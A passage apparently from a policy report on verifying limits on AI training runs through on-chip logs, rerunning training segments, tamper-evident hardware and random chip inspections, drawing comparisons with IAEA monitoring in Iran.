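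A second copy in another place would protect against accidents like this. Sending 1.2 petabytes a month from 100,000 chips takes an average of about 3.7 gigabits a second, which a large data centre could manage. The owner would want to encrypt the copy because it would contain the model's weights. But an owner who holds the only key can still refuse to decrypt the copy. A remote copy encrypted this way would have helped with the missing Karaj recording, but not with the memory cards that Iran withheld.

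The two sides could each hold part of the key, much as both sides sealed Iran's memory cards, but opening the copy would still require both to cooperate. To rule out a refusal, the owner would have to let someone else open the copy without its consent, and few AI companies would accept that for their most valuable models.

Iran's case also casts doubt on Shavit's comparison with an audit. A regulator can fine a company or take away its licence for withholding its accounts, but when Iran withheld data, the IAEA could say only that it was unable to verify what Iran had done. Other governments had to decide how to respond, and they disagreed with Iran about who had broken the nuclear deal first. A state that refused to open its training records would probably also give a political reason, and the refusal alone might not persuade its allies that it was cheating.

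A gap in the records may do more lasting damage in AI than in nuclear monitoring. The IAEA (2022) expected that it could eventually set a new baseline in Iran, a fresh count from which to resume monitoring. Inspectors could likewise recount a country's chips and restart the chips' logs. But they couldn't count the models trained during the gap, since the owner could have copied them anywhere.

Where Iran stored the data is only partly to blame for this. Iran probably wouldn't have allowed the recordings in 2021 if the IAEA had been able to see them, so the alternative may have been no record at all. Sending the data to Vienna would have saved what had already been recorded, but Iran could still have switched off the cameras. It could also keep running its centrifuges without them, whereas in Shavit's server design a chip that can't deliver its hash stops working.

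The legal basis for the monitoring also mattered. The 27 cameras that Iran ordered removed in 2022 were there under the nuclear deal, and Iran regarded that monitoring as voluntary. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*, the order did not cover about 40 others that the IAEA had installed under Iran's basic safeguards agreement.

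## How would a log show that a rule was broken?

A hash in a chip's log shows that the chip's memory held a particular set of numbers at the time of the snapshot. An inspector can't tell from the hash alone whether those numbers belonged to a forbidden model, a permitted one or something else, so the owner has to produce a weight shard that matches the hash exactly, and then a training transcript that explains where the shard came from.

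If the transcript is genuine, the rest of Shavit's check is fairly easy. Inspectors can add up the FLOP, search the data for forbidden material, work out how much of the training was reinforcement learning, or test what the model can do.

The company in the earlier example trains one model on 10,000 H100s for 147 days and crosses the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on day 116. A genuine transcript for a snapshot from day 120 would show about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which breaks the rule. A snapshot from day 50 would not reveal the violation, because the company could supply a genuine transcript up to that day and say that the run had stopped there. The company has a reason to fake the transcript for any snapshot taken after day 116, so inspectors need a way to detect a fake.

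### Rerunning part of the training

Inspectors could repeat the whole training run, but this would take as much computing as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) pointed out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that checked every developer this way would need as much computing as all of them combined.

The repeated run would not give the same weights either. Chips round almost every result, so the order in which they add numbers affects the answer. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A real chip splits a sum among thousands of small processors, which may not finish in the same order each time. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but they grow as each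 training step builds on the last.

Over a short stretch of training, they stay small. Inspectors would therefore check the transcript in segments:

1. They choose two neighbouring checkpoints.
2. They load the earlier one and train it on the data that, according to the owner, came next, with the same settings.
3. They measure how far the result is from the later checkpoint.
4. They accept the segment if the distance is within a tolerance for hardware noise.

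The last segment ends at the snapshot itself, so inspectors compare the result with the shard that the owner produced to match the hash.

The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, with one dimension for each weight. Choi and colleagues divide it by how far the weights moved during the segment, because the same error matters more if the weights hardly changed. If Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the two reported checkpoints and Ŵᵢ is the inspectors' result, the segment passes if

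‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) < ε

where ε is the tolerance. The table shows the test for an imaginary model with only two weights.

| | Weights | Distance from earlier checkpoint | Distance from later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 1.00, 2.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Later checkpoint | 1.30, 2.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rerun if the transcript is true | 1.30, 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Rerun if the owner hid some data | 1.24, 2.32 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

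The error is about 2% of the movement if the transcript is true and 22% if the owner hid some data. With a tolerance of 5%, the true transcript passes and the false one fails.

Setting the tolerance is harder for a real model. An owner can hide data within a tolerance that is too loose, but honest owners will fail if it is too tight. Even if an honest segment fails only once in 1,000 checks, inspectors who check 5,000 segments a year will wrongly suspect about five. Choi and colleagues suggest rerunning a failed segment several times to see whether the owner's result is a clear outlier.

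### Proof-of-learning and Shavit's harder problem

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of checking, which Shavit adapted. In a dispute over who trained a model, a thief would have the finished weights but not the checkpoints saved during training.

Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers on 50,000 pictures each, for 200 passes through the data. When they repeated the smaller model's training from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, the final weights were about 95% as far from the original weights as those of a separately trained model. When they restarted from the recorded weights at every step, the largest error was about 0.1% of the distance between separately trained models. A tolerance can therefore separate honest reruns from unrelated models if the checkpoints are close enough together. One checkpoint per pass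 was enough in these experiments.

To reduce computation, Jia and colleagues had the inspector rerun only the segments with the largest changes in the weights, where they expected a forger's errors to be easiest to see. Other researchers later found ways to fake records that passed these checks. By 2023, the field still relied on rules of thumb that nobody had proved secure.

Shavit's problem is harder because the chip owner can edit a true transcript instead of having to invent one, as a model thief must. A thief also gains little if faking the record costs more than training the model, but a government hiding a forbidden model might be willing to pay twice what the original run cost.

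Shavit calls this problem "Proof-of-Training-Transcript". The true transcript T contains the settings M, the data D and the checkpoints W, and it leads to the weights Wₜ. A solution consists of rules R for how the owner trains and reports, and a test V that inspectors run.

- V has to accept a true transcript almost every time: Pr[V(T, Wₜ) = accept] > 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
- A transcript T′ counts as a fake if its data or settings differ enough from the true ones: d₁(D, D′) ≥ δ₃ or d₂(M, M′) ≥ δ₄. Here d₁ counts the data points that the owner added or removed, and d₂ measures the change in settings.
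- The solution is J-efficient if V takes at most J computing time.
- It is F-hard if no method A that takes less than F computing time can turn T into a fake that passes with Pr[V(A(T), Wₜ) = accept] > 1 − δ₂.

Inspectors want J to be far less than the compute used in the original run and F to be far more. For the 147-day run, a J of 1% of that compute would occupy 100 chips for 147 days. An F of ten times that compute would occupy all 10,000 of the owner's chips for four years.

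If δ₂ is small, the last condition rules out only fakes that almost always pass, so it would allow a fake that passes half the time. Choi and colleagues later used a stricter condition: inspectors must reject, with probability at least 1 − δ₂, every fake that anyone could feasibly compute. They did not claim to have a method that provably meets it.

Baker and colleagues argue that the owner may have less computing power to build a fake than Shavit feared. If inspectors can account for nearly all the time on the owner's chips, little is left for faking. The owner could still use chips that inspectors don't know about, so this argument depends on a complete count of chips.

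An inspector has the hash of only one shard, so an owner might try to invent a different model that contains the same shard. Shavit had an intuition, but no proof, that this would be about as hard as faking a whole transcript, because the invented parts would need a believable training history of their own and would have to produce the right signals for the real shard at every step.

### Experiments on GPT-2

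Checking a few random segments may miss a record that is false at only one point. In the example, the company wants to pass off a 120-day-old model as one that is 46 days old. It could report the real checkpoints from the last 46 days and lie only about where they started. Every segment except the one containing the lie would then pass a rerun.

Choi and colleagues looked for tests that took little enough computation to run on every segment. They used the fact that a language model is unusually good at predicting text it has just seen in training. Their score for a piece of text is the model's average error on text held back from training, minus its error on that piece. The score jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the text and then slowly fades. Inspectors can check whether each checkpoint shows this jump for the data that the owner says the model trained on just before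 it.

They trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They ran the training for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. They also found the effect in Pythia, a family of models whose developers had published the exact order of the training data. They then faked the GPT-2 records in four ways.

| Fake | What they did | How they detected it |
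|---|---|---|
| Joining two runs | Switched to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | The weights jumped, and later checkpoints showed no trace of the data from before the switch |
| Inventing checkpoints | Calculated points on a line between two real checkpoints | The expected jumps in score were missing |
| Hiding extra data | Added 50% more web text, or 5% more data in the form of computer code, to one segment | The score test failed, but the weights moved unusually far and a rerun gave a different result |
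| Skipping data | Left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | Too many pieces of text had unusually low jumps in score |

The new tests need only about 1% of the data in each segment and about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting reruns of suspicious segments.

These results are encouraging, but the fakes were fairly simple and the model had about 1/8,000 as many weights as the trillion-weight model in the example. Choi and colleagues expected to miss small amounts of hidden data in a few segments. That much data would be enough to plant a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes a model misbehave. An owner might also combine tricks, such as adding some data and skipping the same amount so that the weights don't move unusually far. The score jumps became weaker late in training, at least in the smallest Pythia model, but were clearer in larger models.

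### Exact reruns in 2025 and 2026

If rerunning a training segment gave exactly the same weights, inspectors would not need to allow for small differences, and even one hidden data point would make the segment fail the check. By 2026, developers could reproduce some training runs exactly.

The easier version is deterministic training, which gives identical results every time on the same kind of machine in the same set-up. *DASH* (2026) describes it as increasingly standard in industry, partly because it helps engineers find faults, but reports that it can cut training speed by up to 37.9%. At that rate, the 147-day run would take about 237 days. The paper's own method of scheduling the calculations makes one compute-heavy part of deterministic training up to 28% faster. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek made its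 training system for DeepSeek-V4 deterministic from end to end, which shows that exact repetition is possible for a leading model, at least within one company's system.

Inspectors may have different or fewer chips, and either can change the order in which the numbers are added, and therefore the result. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this problem for a smaller model in *OPEN-1B*. They fixed the order of every sum, the way each chip rounds, the random numbers and the order of the data, so anyone can repeat any step of the run on a single Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get the same result down to the last digit. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

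The model has 1.61 billion weights and took 48 H100s about a month to train on 400 billion tokens. At the speed they measured on eight chips, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a step. The main drawback is that training ran about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software, or nearly seven times slower with a hash at every step. They expect to remove most of the slowdown from hashing by computing the hashes on the chip, as Shavit proposed. But even without hashing, a fivefold slowdown would stretch the 147-day run to two years, and that run is also about 30,000 times larger than theirs.

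*Hawkeye* (2026) exactly reproduces an Nvidia chip's matrix multiplications, the main calculations in training, on an ordinary processor. If this worked for everything else a chip does in training, the owner could train at full speed and inspectors would do the extra work.

Exact reruns would also save storage, because owners would no longer have to keep every weight snapshot. Inspectors could recreate the shard from the last checkpoint, hash it and compare the result with the chip's log.

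Inspectors would still have to choose the right segments. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) worked on this problem in *ReplayAudit*, a system for checking a company that fine-tunes (further trains) a model for a client. The company seals its records with hashes before the auditor randomly chooses which steps to repeat. In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, they repeated 2,100 steps exactly. If k of N steps are false and the auditor repeats s of them, the chance of choosing at least one false step is

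P = 1 − C(N − k, s) ÷ C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps out of N. With 10 checks in a run of 200 steps, the chance is 5% if one step is false and about 41% if ten are.

For the 147-day run with hourly checkpoints, inspectors would have to rerun about 45 of the 3,528 segments to have a 90% chance of catching an owner who had faked 5% of them. If the owner had faked only one segment, the same 45 reruns would have a 1.3% chance of finding it.

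Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by checking steps more often when their error levels or weight changes were unusual. In two tests with altered training settings, this cut audit time by 49% and 67%. It worked badly for skipped steps, which looked ordinary in the records, and one such audit took 38% longer than random checks. The company also reports the error levels and weight changes itself, so it could make a false step look normal. A few random checks of ordinary-looking segments would still be necessary.

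### Committing to the data in advance

A rerun can show that a transcript leads to the right weights, but an owner might find a false transcript that leads to the same weights. Earlier researchers showed that someone who knows the desired result can choose starting weights to suit it, or create or reorder data to push the model towards it.

Shavit's defence is precommitment, in which the chip logs a hash of the settings and data before training starts. At that point the owner doesn't know what weights the chip will later record in a snapshot, so it can't choose false data to match them. The "mailbox" for declarations at enrichment plants works in a similar way.

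Choi and colleagues have the developer derive the run's seed, a short number, from the training data. The developer hashes every data point, joins the hashes, adds a random number of its choice and hashes the result. A public program then uses the seed to generate both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes even one character in the data, the seed changes, and the reported checkpoints no longer fit the new order. Inspectors can confirm the order with the same score test they use to look for skipped data.

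This works for a fixed collection of text. It also works if the data arrives in large batches, because the developer can calculate a new seed for each batch. But neither Shavit nor Choi and colleagues had a solution for reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist until the run is under way.

Baker and colleagues think inspectors may be able to check how the developer generated the data instead. This has become more realistic since 2025. One obstacle was that developers often use different software to generate text and to train, and the two programs can calculate slightly different results from the same weights. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to make the results match exactly, even if the developer splits the model across different numbers of chips. According to *Reproducibility is the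 New Copyleft* (2026), the teams behind two open-source tools, SGLang and slime, have made an entire reinforcement learning run reproducible.

With such software, a developer could commit in advance to the starting weights, the tasks, the scoring program and the random seeds. Inspectors could then regenerate a sample of the model's attempts and check that they got the same text and scores. They couldn't do this for attempts that relied on a live website or a person's rating. The developer would have to record the website's responses and the ratings during the run, and inspectors would need another way to check them.

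### Checking without seeing the model

Xia and colleagues let the auditor see the model and the data. That may suit a client checking its own supplier, but few AI companies would show their best model to a rival government. Shavit therefore proposed a trusted cluster, a small group of chips with no outside connection or permanent storage, on which both sides agree to run the checks.

The owner first gives inspectors only hashes of the transcript. It may also have to reveal how far the weights moved between checkpoints, so inspectors can look for suspicious jumps. Inspectors choose the segments to check, and the owner loads the weights, data and settings into the cluster. The cluster confirms that these match the hashes, reruns the segments and reports only whether the transcript passed. It can then check the transcript against the rules in the same way, for example by adding up the FLOP.

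Both sides need to be able to trust the result. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors supply, guard and operate the computers, so that they know the owner hasn't rigged the test. People whom the owner trusts would control the room around the computers. They would block radio signals, restrict the cables and make sure that nobody leaves with a storage device, so that the owner knows the model hasn't left the room.

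Limiting the answers to pass or fail protects the model's weights well. Even if inspectors secretly designed 1,000 tests to extract the weights, the answers would reveal at most 125 bytes, while the weights in the example take up 2 terabytes. But a few answers could reveal a smaller secret, such as whether the company uses a certain training method, so the owner would want to read the tests beforehand. That conflicts with Shavit's plan to keep some tests secret, and the two sides would have to settle this before they could use the cluster.

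The cluster also has to be large enough. With the 500 chips assumed earlier, the 45 reruns above would take more than five weeks. Shavit also expected inspectors to need a separate cluster for each type of chip. Alternatively, the owner could rerun a segment on its own chips and save more checkpoints along the way, so inspectors would have to repeat only a few minutes of training.

Cryptography might eventually make the cluster unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. In 2023, Shavit considered such proofs far too slow for large training runs. Xia and colleagues cite newer systems that can prove fine-tuning steps, which involve much less computing, but generating the proofs still requires heavy computation.

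### How this compares with a safeguards review

An IAEA inspector also starts with a declaration and looks for records that contradict it. If the operator says it moved four cylinders on Tuesday and the camera shows five, the inspector can see the fifth without the operator's help and ask about it. A hash doesn't reveal the data it was computed from, so chip inspectors need the owner to supply that data and explain it.

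Chip inspectors can repeat the training they are checking, which gives them one advantage over the IAEA. The IAEA can measure the uranium that a plant produced in March, but it can't repeat that month's production to see whether the same feed gives the same product. With good enough software, chip inspectors can repeat an hour of training months later and get the same numbers.

Both kinds of review can miss small amounts of cheating. A small amount of hidden data can fall within the tolerance of an approximate rerun, just as missing uranium can fall within the measurement uncertainty at a large plant. Chip inspectors could keep their tolerances secret, as the IAEA does with some of its measurement errors. Exact reruns would remove this problem for chips, though not for uranium.

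A failed transcript is harder to follow up than a discrepancy at a plant, where inspectors can measure the material. The failure shows that the owner's explanation is wrong, but inspectors can't tell from the shard alone how large the real run was or what data went into it. Unless the owner then produces the true transcript, inspectors may be able to prove that it lied but not which rule it broke.

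## How could an inspector trust a log inside the owner's machine?

An AI chip sits in its owner's building, where the owner can attack it with any tool. In a 2023 design, Shavit accepts that the owner may defeat the chip's protections, but assumes that an inspector who examines the chip later will see the damage. Shavit argues that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, especially if its packaging shows signs of tampering.

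Inspectors can examine a random sample of chips, because an owner that wants to hide a large training run has to tamper with all the chips involved, and inspectors need to find only one. Suppose the owner alters 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, and inspectors examine 30 at random. They have about a 96% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If they recognise the damage on an altered chip only half the time, their chance of catching the owner falls to about 79%. If the attack leaves no marks, the chance is zero, however many chips they examine.

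A careful owner will therefore look for attacks that leave no marks, such as replacing the firmware, stealing the chip's secret key or persuading the chipmaker to build in a hidden flaw. The chip needs other protections against these attacks.

### What each protection is for

The owner's simplest way to cheat is to use one chip for a forbidden run and show the inspector an identical one that ran weather forecasts all month. Chipmakers often burn a serial number into each chip, and the inspector would compare it with the number drawn for the sample. A match would also confirm that the owner hasn't secretly sold the chip. But Scher and Thiergart don't consider basic serial numbers reliable against a determined cheat. They suggest identifying each chip by a secret key or by tiny physical differences from manufacturing, much as the IAEA identifies a metal cap seal by its scratches.

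The owner could instead keep the right chip and install firmware that doesn't log. Secure boot, the signature check described earlier, is meant to prevent this. Baker and colleagues consider it a basic requirement for any such log. If secure boot is optional, they count turning it off as tampering, so the chip also needs a way to show that secure boot was always on.

A valid signature doesn't guarantee that firmware keeps a log, because chipmakers have already signed many versions that don't. An owner could reinstall last year's version, train a model and switch back before the inspector arrived. Rollback protection prevents this by making the chip refuse any version older than the newest one it has run. But the owner could still train without a log by waiting until just before the inspection to install the logging version. Shavit therefore suggests that chips use remote attestation to prove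 at an earlier date that they have updated. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could request attestation at random times and demand a fast answer, leaving the owner no time to swap firmware.

These checks all start from a small part of the chip called the hardware root of trust, which holds the secret keys and the first code that runs when the chip starts. That code checks the next piece of software before starting it, that software checks the piece after it, and so on. If the root of trust is sound, the chip will detect unauthorised changes to the later software. But someone who steals its keys can sign false logs and attestations that look genuine. If an AI chip lacks the hardware for attestation, Shavit suggests permanently attaching the chip to a host processor that has this hardware and can manage the logging.

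Tamper-evident packaging is meant to reveal whether the owner has opened the chip to get around these checks or extract the key. An inspector would look for damage to the packaging and to the parts that check and run the logging firmware. They could do this at the data centre or at a neutral site, since AI chips usually sit in servers that are easy to remove. Shavit expects security-conscious owners to prefer the neutral site, because they can remove the storage first and keep inspectors out of the data centre.

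The cause of damage won't always be obvious, because technicians move servers, replace faulty parts and repair cooling systems. If 0.5% of 100,000 chips were accidentally marked each year, the owner would have 500 to explain and could try to pass off an attack as another accident. Inspectors can't recheck what a chip did last month the way they can remeasure uranium after finding a broken seal. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident security cameras, which could at least show who opened the server and when.

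### Trusting the designer and the factory

The inspector also has to trust the company that designed the chip and the factory that made it. If the United States and China agreed to limit training, China would have to rely on logs from American-designed chips, and the United States might have to rely on logs from Chinese-designed ones. A government could secretly have its chipmaker add a command that switches off the log, or have the factory keep a copy of every chip's secret key, and neither would leave any damage for an inspector to find.

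Shavit considers a full solution to this problem beyond the scope of the proposal. Shavit recommends open-source components, including OpenTitan, a root of trust from a Google project. Caliptra is a similar design from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. By 2023, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to build Caliptra into their chips.

A published design doesn't prove that the factory made the chip to match. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not in control of it. They suggest that inspectors take a random sample of chips, strip off the layers one by one and scan each with an electron microscope. The semiconductor industry already uses this method to investigate faults and settle disputes over copied designs.

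A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with details measured in nanometres, so a full scan would be slow. Inspectors could save time by scanning only the security circuits and working on several parts at once. Scanning destroys the chip, but 100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 million, which is little compared with the price of a large data centre.

Even if the scan matches the design, inspectors still have to check the design for hidden flaws. The chipmaker would have to disclose at least the parts that matter for security, possibly to a rival government. Baker and colleagues think this may harm chipmakers less than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs.

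The first code that the chip runs is often written into it permanently at the factory, so nobody can correct a mistake in it later. A malicious version could also report the hash of the legitimate version when the chip attests to its own firmware. Inspectors may therefore have to read this code directly from the memory of the chips they take apart.

Finally, the chipmaker normally decides which firmware gets signed, but a government that distrusts the chipmaker won't want to leave that decision to it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector could decide instead, and the chips would stop accepting the chipmaker's old key. The owner would then worry that the inspector might approve firmware that spies on the owner or stops its chips. Requiring signatures from both sides would address both concerns, but either side could then block an urgent security update.

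### Two rules from the IAEA

The IAEA requires independent testing for its seals, and this testing also covers its unattended monitoring systems. Outside specialists have tested the network devices that carry data to Vienna. AI chips need the same kind of testing because researchers, some with very small budgets, have repeatedly defeated the security features of leading companies' chips.

Chipmakers seem to use outside testers less than the IAEA does. Security researchers told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. At the time of the study, Nvidia had no programme that paid outsiders for reporting flaws. Its chips also ran security functions on a processor that also handled other tasks, but many of the experts interviewed preferred a separate security module because it is easier to protect.

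Commercial pressure partly explains this. A security feature can slow a chip down, and fixing a flaw can delay the chip's release. The problem is especially hard for on-chip logs because the same chip does the work and keeps the record. If governments demand a more secure recorder, the chipmaker may have to change or delay the whole product.

The IAEA's other rule, for material that is hard to reach, is to use two devices that fail in different ways. A chip's secure boot, rollback protection, attestation and signed log don't meet this rule, because all four depend on the same root of trust. Suppose an owner has a 5% chance of defeating any one of them. The chance of defeating all four would be 1 in 160,000 if they were fully independent, but it is still 5% if one stolen key defeats them all.

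Physical packaging is a more independent safeguard, because a stolen key can't repair a damaged case. But it offers no protection if the factory kept a copy of the key. To follow the IAEA's rule, a second device would have to come from a different supplier and use a different method.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each future AI chip to remove single points of failure. Each block would separately check that the chip still had permission to run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that 10,000 blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of the space on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one, but the blocks would presumably share a design, so a flaw in it would affect all of them. The blocks are also meant to stop a chip from running, so a log would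 need its own protection.

### How close such chips are

In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers judged that many commercial chips already have most of the necessary features. But chipmakers don't usually design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed improving security in stages, starting with firmware updates. They called tamper-evident chips a promising and relatively feasible next step, which could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Later chips would move towards full tamper-proofing, making physical inspections less necessary. They estimated that leading companies could build adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years.

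Scher and Thiergart rated the separate parts later in 2024.

| Feature | Feasibility | Time to design and introduce | Existing AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable chip identity | High | 1–3 years | Many have a version, but its strength is unclear |
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 years | Inspectors could add some measures |
| Tamper-proof chips | Medium | 1–5 years | Inspectors may be able to add some measures |
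| Secure signing and other cryptography | Medium | 1–3 years | Many have it, but its strength is unclear |
| Protected area for running approved code | Medium | 1–4 years | The H100 has one for single-chip use |

"High" means that Scher and Thiergart knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably make the necessary advances in a year. Scher and Thiergart call a chip "tamper-proof" if it stops working when someone breaks into it. The IAEA's electronic seal similarly erases its keys when someone opens the housing, but losing a $30,000 chip to a false alarm would cost much more than losing a seal.

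These estimates assume that governments are as determined to act as the United States was after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the ratings. The ratings are also not entirely independent of Aarne and colleagues' work, which Scher and Thiergart cite for every feature in the table.

Once companies have designed secure chips, owners still have to buy enough of them, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds four years for this. If leading companies started in January 2027, chips with these features would be widespread some time between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder for governments to require the features everywhere.

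Chipmakers already sell some of the parts. The H100 has secret keys permanently built in at the factory, a signature check when it starts, and remote attestation. It also appears to have rollback protection, although Scher and Thiergart doubt it is strong enough. But the earlier work by Monfared and colleagues found that the H100 has no sealed log.

As of April 2026, there was little sign of a complete system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed on-chip meters for counting a chip's operations as an idea that still needs research and lacks a working prototype. It also cited an assessment in which Barnett and colleagues found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Both judgements rely on public information, so a chipmaker may have made more progress than it has announced.

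How secure the chips need to be depends on who might attack them. A company may not want to risk its licence on an attack that an inspector could discover. A government may have its own chip laboratories, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against state-level attackers as an open challenge. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tamper evidence, as in IAEA verification, is a more appropriate goal than absolute tamper-proofing. That seems right if inspectors can reach the chips. If a government stops letting them in, as Iran did, no inspector will be there to see the signs of tampering.

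### Chips that are already in use

New security features don't protect the chips that companies already own. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Baker and colleagues calculated that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing 20.2 million chips would cost about $600 billion. Owners will eventually replace many of them, but a government that wanted an agreement soon couldn't wait for that.

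Firmware updates would be the fastest option for chips that already have secure boot. Scher and Thiergart considered a related update that would make existing chips stop working unless someone renewed their licence. They thought it would take one to three years and, on its own, was very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state. Security cameras around the chips might make it effective, though inspectors would need access to install them. Logging firmware would face similar attacks and might benefit from the same cameras.

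Inspectors could also add seals or special packaging to some older chips. These would show whether someone had opened a chip, but they couldn't make it keep a log. If the chip has no way to reject unsigned firmware, its owner could turn off the log without breaking a seal.

Inspectors can't rule out training runs that could be done on chips without trustworthy logs. Shavit estimated that about 4,000 H100s could complete a training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A country with that many unmonitored H100s could exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP without using its newer chips. Shavit expected older chips to matter less as new ones became faster, but owners can still combine the older ones.

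Recorders outside the chip might fill part of this gap. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether such recorders could cover every case. As a last resort, they propose switching off hardware that inspectors can't verify and continuously checking that it stays off. That may work for a few old servers, but a company would have strong reasons to resist switching off half of its data centre.

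### Proving that firmware does its job

Even if everyone can read the logging firmware, they may overlook a mistake. People have examined the Linux operating system for decades, yet Baker and colleagues report that researchers found over 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. Formal verification offers stronger evidence by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, including inputs nobody has tested. A computer can check the proof, so a suspicious government doesn't have to trust the person or AI that wrote it.

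In 2025, Baker and colleagues described formal verification as labour-intensive and difficult for complex software. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years of expert work. They thought progress in AI could reduce this work and make the method practical for more software.

Logging firmware is a good candidate for this method because it has a narrow job and can be much smaller than a general operating system. Governments would need a proof that the firmware records every snapshot it should, since a program proven never to crash might still skip every tenth one. They would also need the hardware checks described above to confirm that the chip is running the firmware that was proven correct.

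### Signing keys that have to last for years

Inspectors have to be able to trust a chip's signatures for as long as it is in use, which may be five years or more. A signature method that is secure when the chip leaves the factory may not stay secure that long, because a large enough quantum computer could break the methods that most computers have relied on for decades. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand such attacks.

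An owner who could forge the chipmaker's signature could install firmware that kept no log, and one who could forge the chip's own signature could send the inspector false attestations. Neither would require opening the chip, so the inspector would find no damage.

The IAEA chooses the length of its cryptographic keys mainly by how long the data need protection, and it plans for changes in cryptography. It can also replace a seal or camera when the old type is no longer secure. A chip is harder to update if the signature check is part of its hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that when built-in cryptography becomes outdated, the hardware must be replaced too. In the off-switch design, for example, the keys that the security blocks use to check permission are a permanent part of the chip.

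Inspectors could still rely on hashes they had received and stored before anyone could forge the signatures. Hashes that existed only on the chips would be less trustworthy, because an owner with forged firmware might have changed them. This is one reason to send hashes to the inspector's server soon after each snapshot.

Chipmakers could also design new chips to require two signatures based on different mathematics, one of them from the post-quantum standards. An attacker would then have to break both methods, much as a thief at a nuclear plant may have to defeat both a seal and a camera. Older chips with only a vulnerable method built into their hardware would need replacing, or inspectors would have to stop relying on those chips' signatures.

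## How many chips must be inspected, and how often?

To catch a forbidden training run, inspectors need to find only one chip that logged a hash from it. Shavit calculated how many randomly chosen chips they would have to inspect to make that likely.

### The chance that one chip reveals the run

The paper's title refers to Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022 with about 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s secretly does a forbidden training run of that size in 30 days. An H100 at full speed performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the company needs about 222 of them.

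If an inspector picks one of the 100,000 chips at random, the chance that it took part in the run is 0.22%. The chip must also hold a snapshot from it. At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip takes three in 30 days on average, and the chance that it takes none is e⁻³, or about 5%. The chance that the chip both took part and holds a snapshot is therefore 95% of 0.22%, or about 0.21%.

Each inspection has a 99.789% chance of finding nothing, so the chance that 1,090 inspections all find nothing is 0.99789^1,090, or 10%. Inspectors who examine about 1,090 chips every 30 days therefore have a 90% chance of catching the company. That comes to about 13,300 inspections a year, equal to more than an eighth of the company's chips.

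The general formula uses these symbols:

- s is the number of chips that inspectors examine in each monitoring period.
- p is the chance of detection they want.
- H is the size of the run in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period in days.
- C is the number of chips the owner has.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day.

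The run needs H ÷ (aT) chips. The chance that one randomly chosen chip took part and holds a snapshot is

q = H ÷ (aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ))

A run of T days spans T ÷ Tₘ monitoring periods, so inspectors examine sT ÷ Tₘ chips over its length. The chance that they miss every time is (1 − q) raised to that power. They want this to be no more than 1 − p, which gives

s ≥ (Tₘ ÷ T) × ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

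Two of the formula's assumptions favour the owner. It treats every chip as if it had run for only one monitoring period, although chips collect more snapshots in a longer run. It also assumes that chips train at full speed. Real training is slower, so it takes more chips or more days and leaves more snapshots.

### Run size, chip stock and snapshot rate

If q is small and inspectors want a 90% chance of detection, the number of inspections per year is close to

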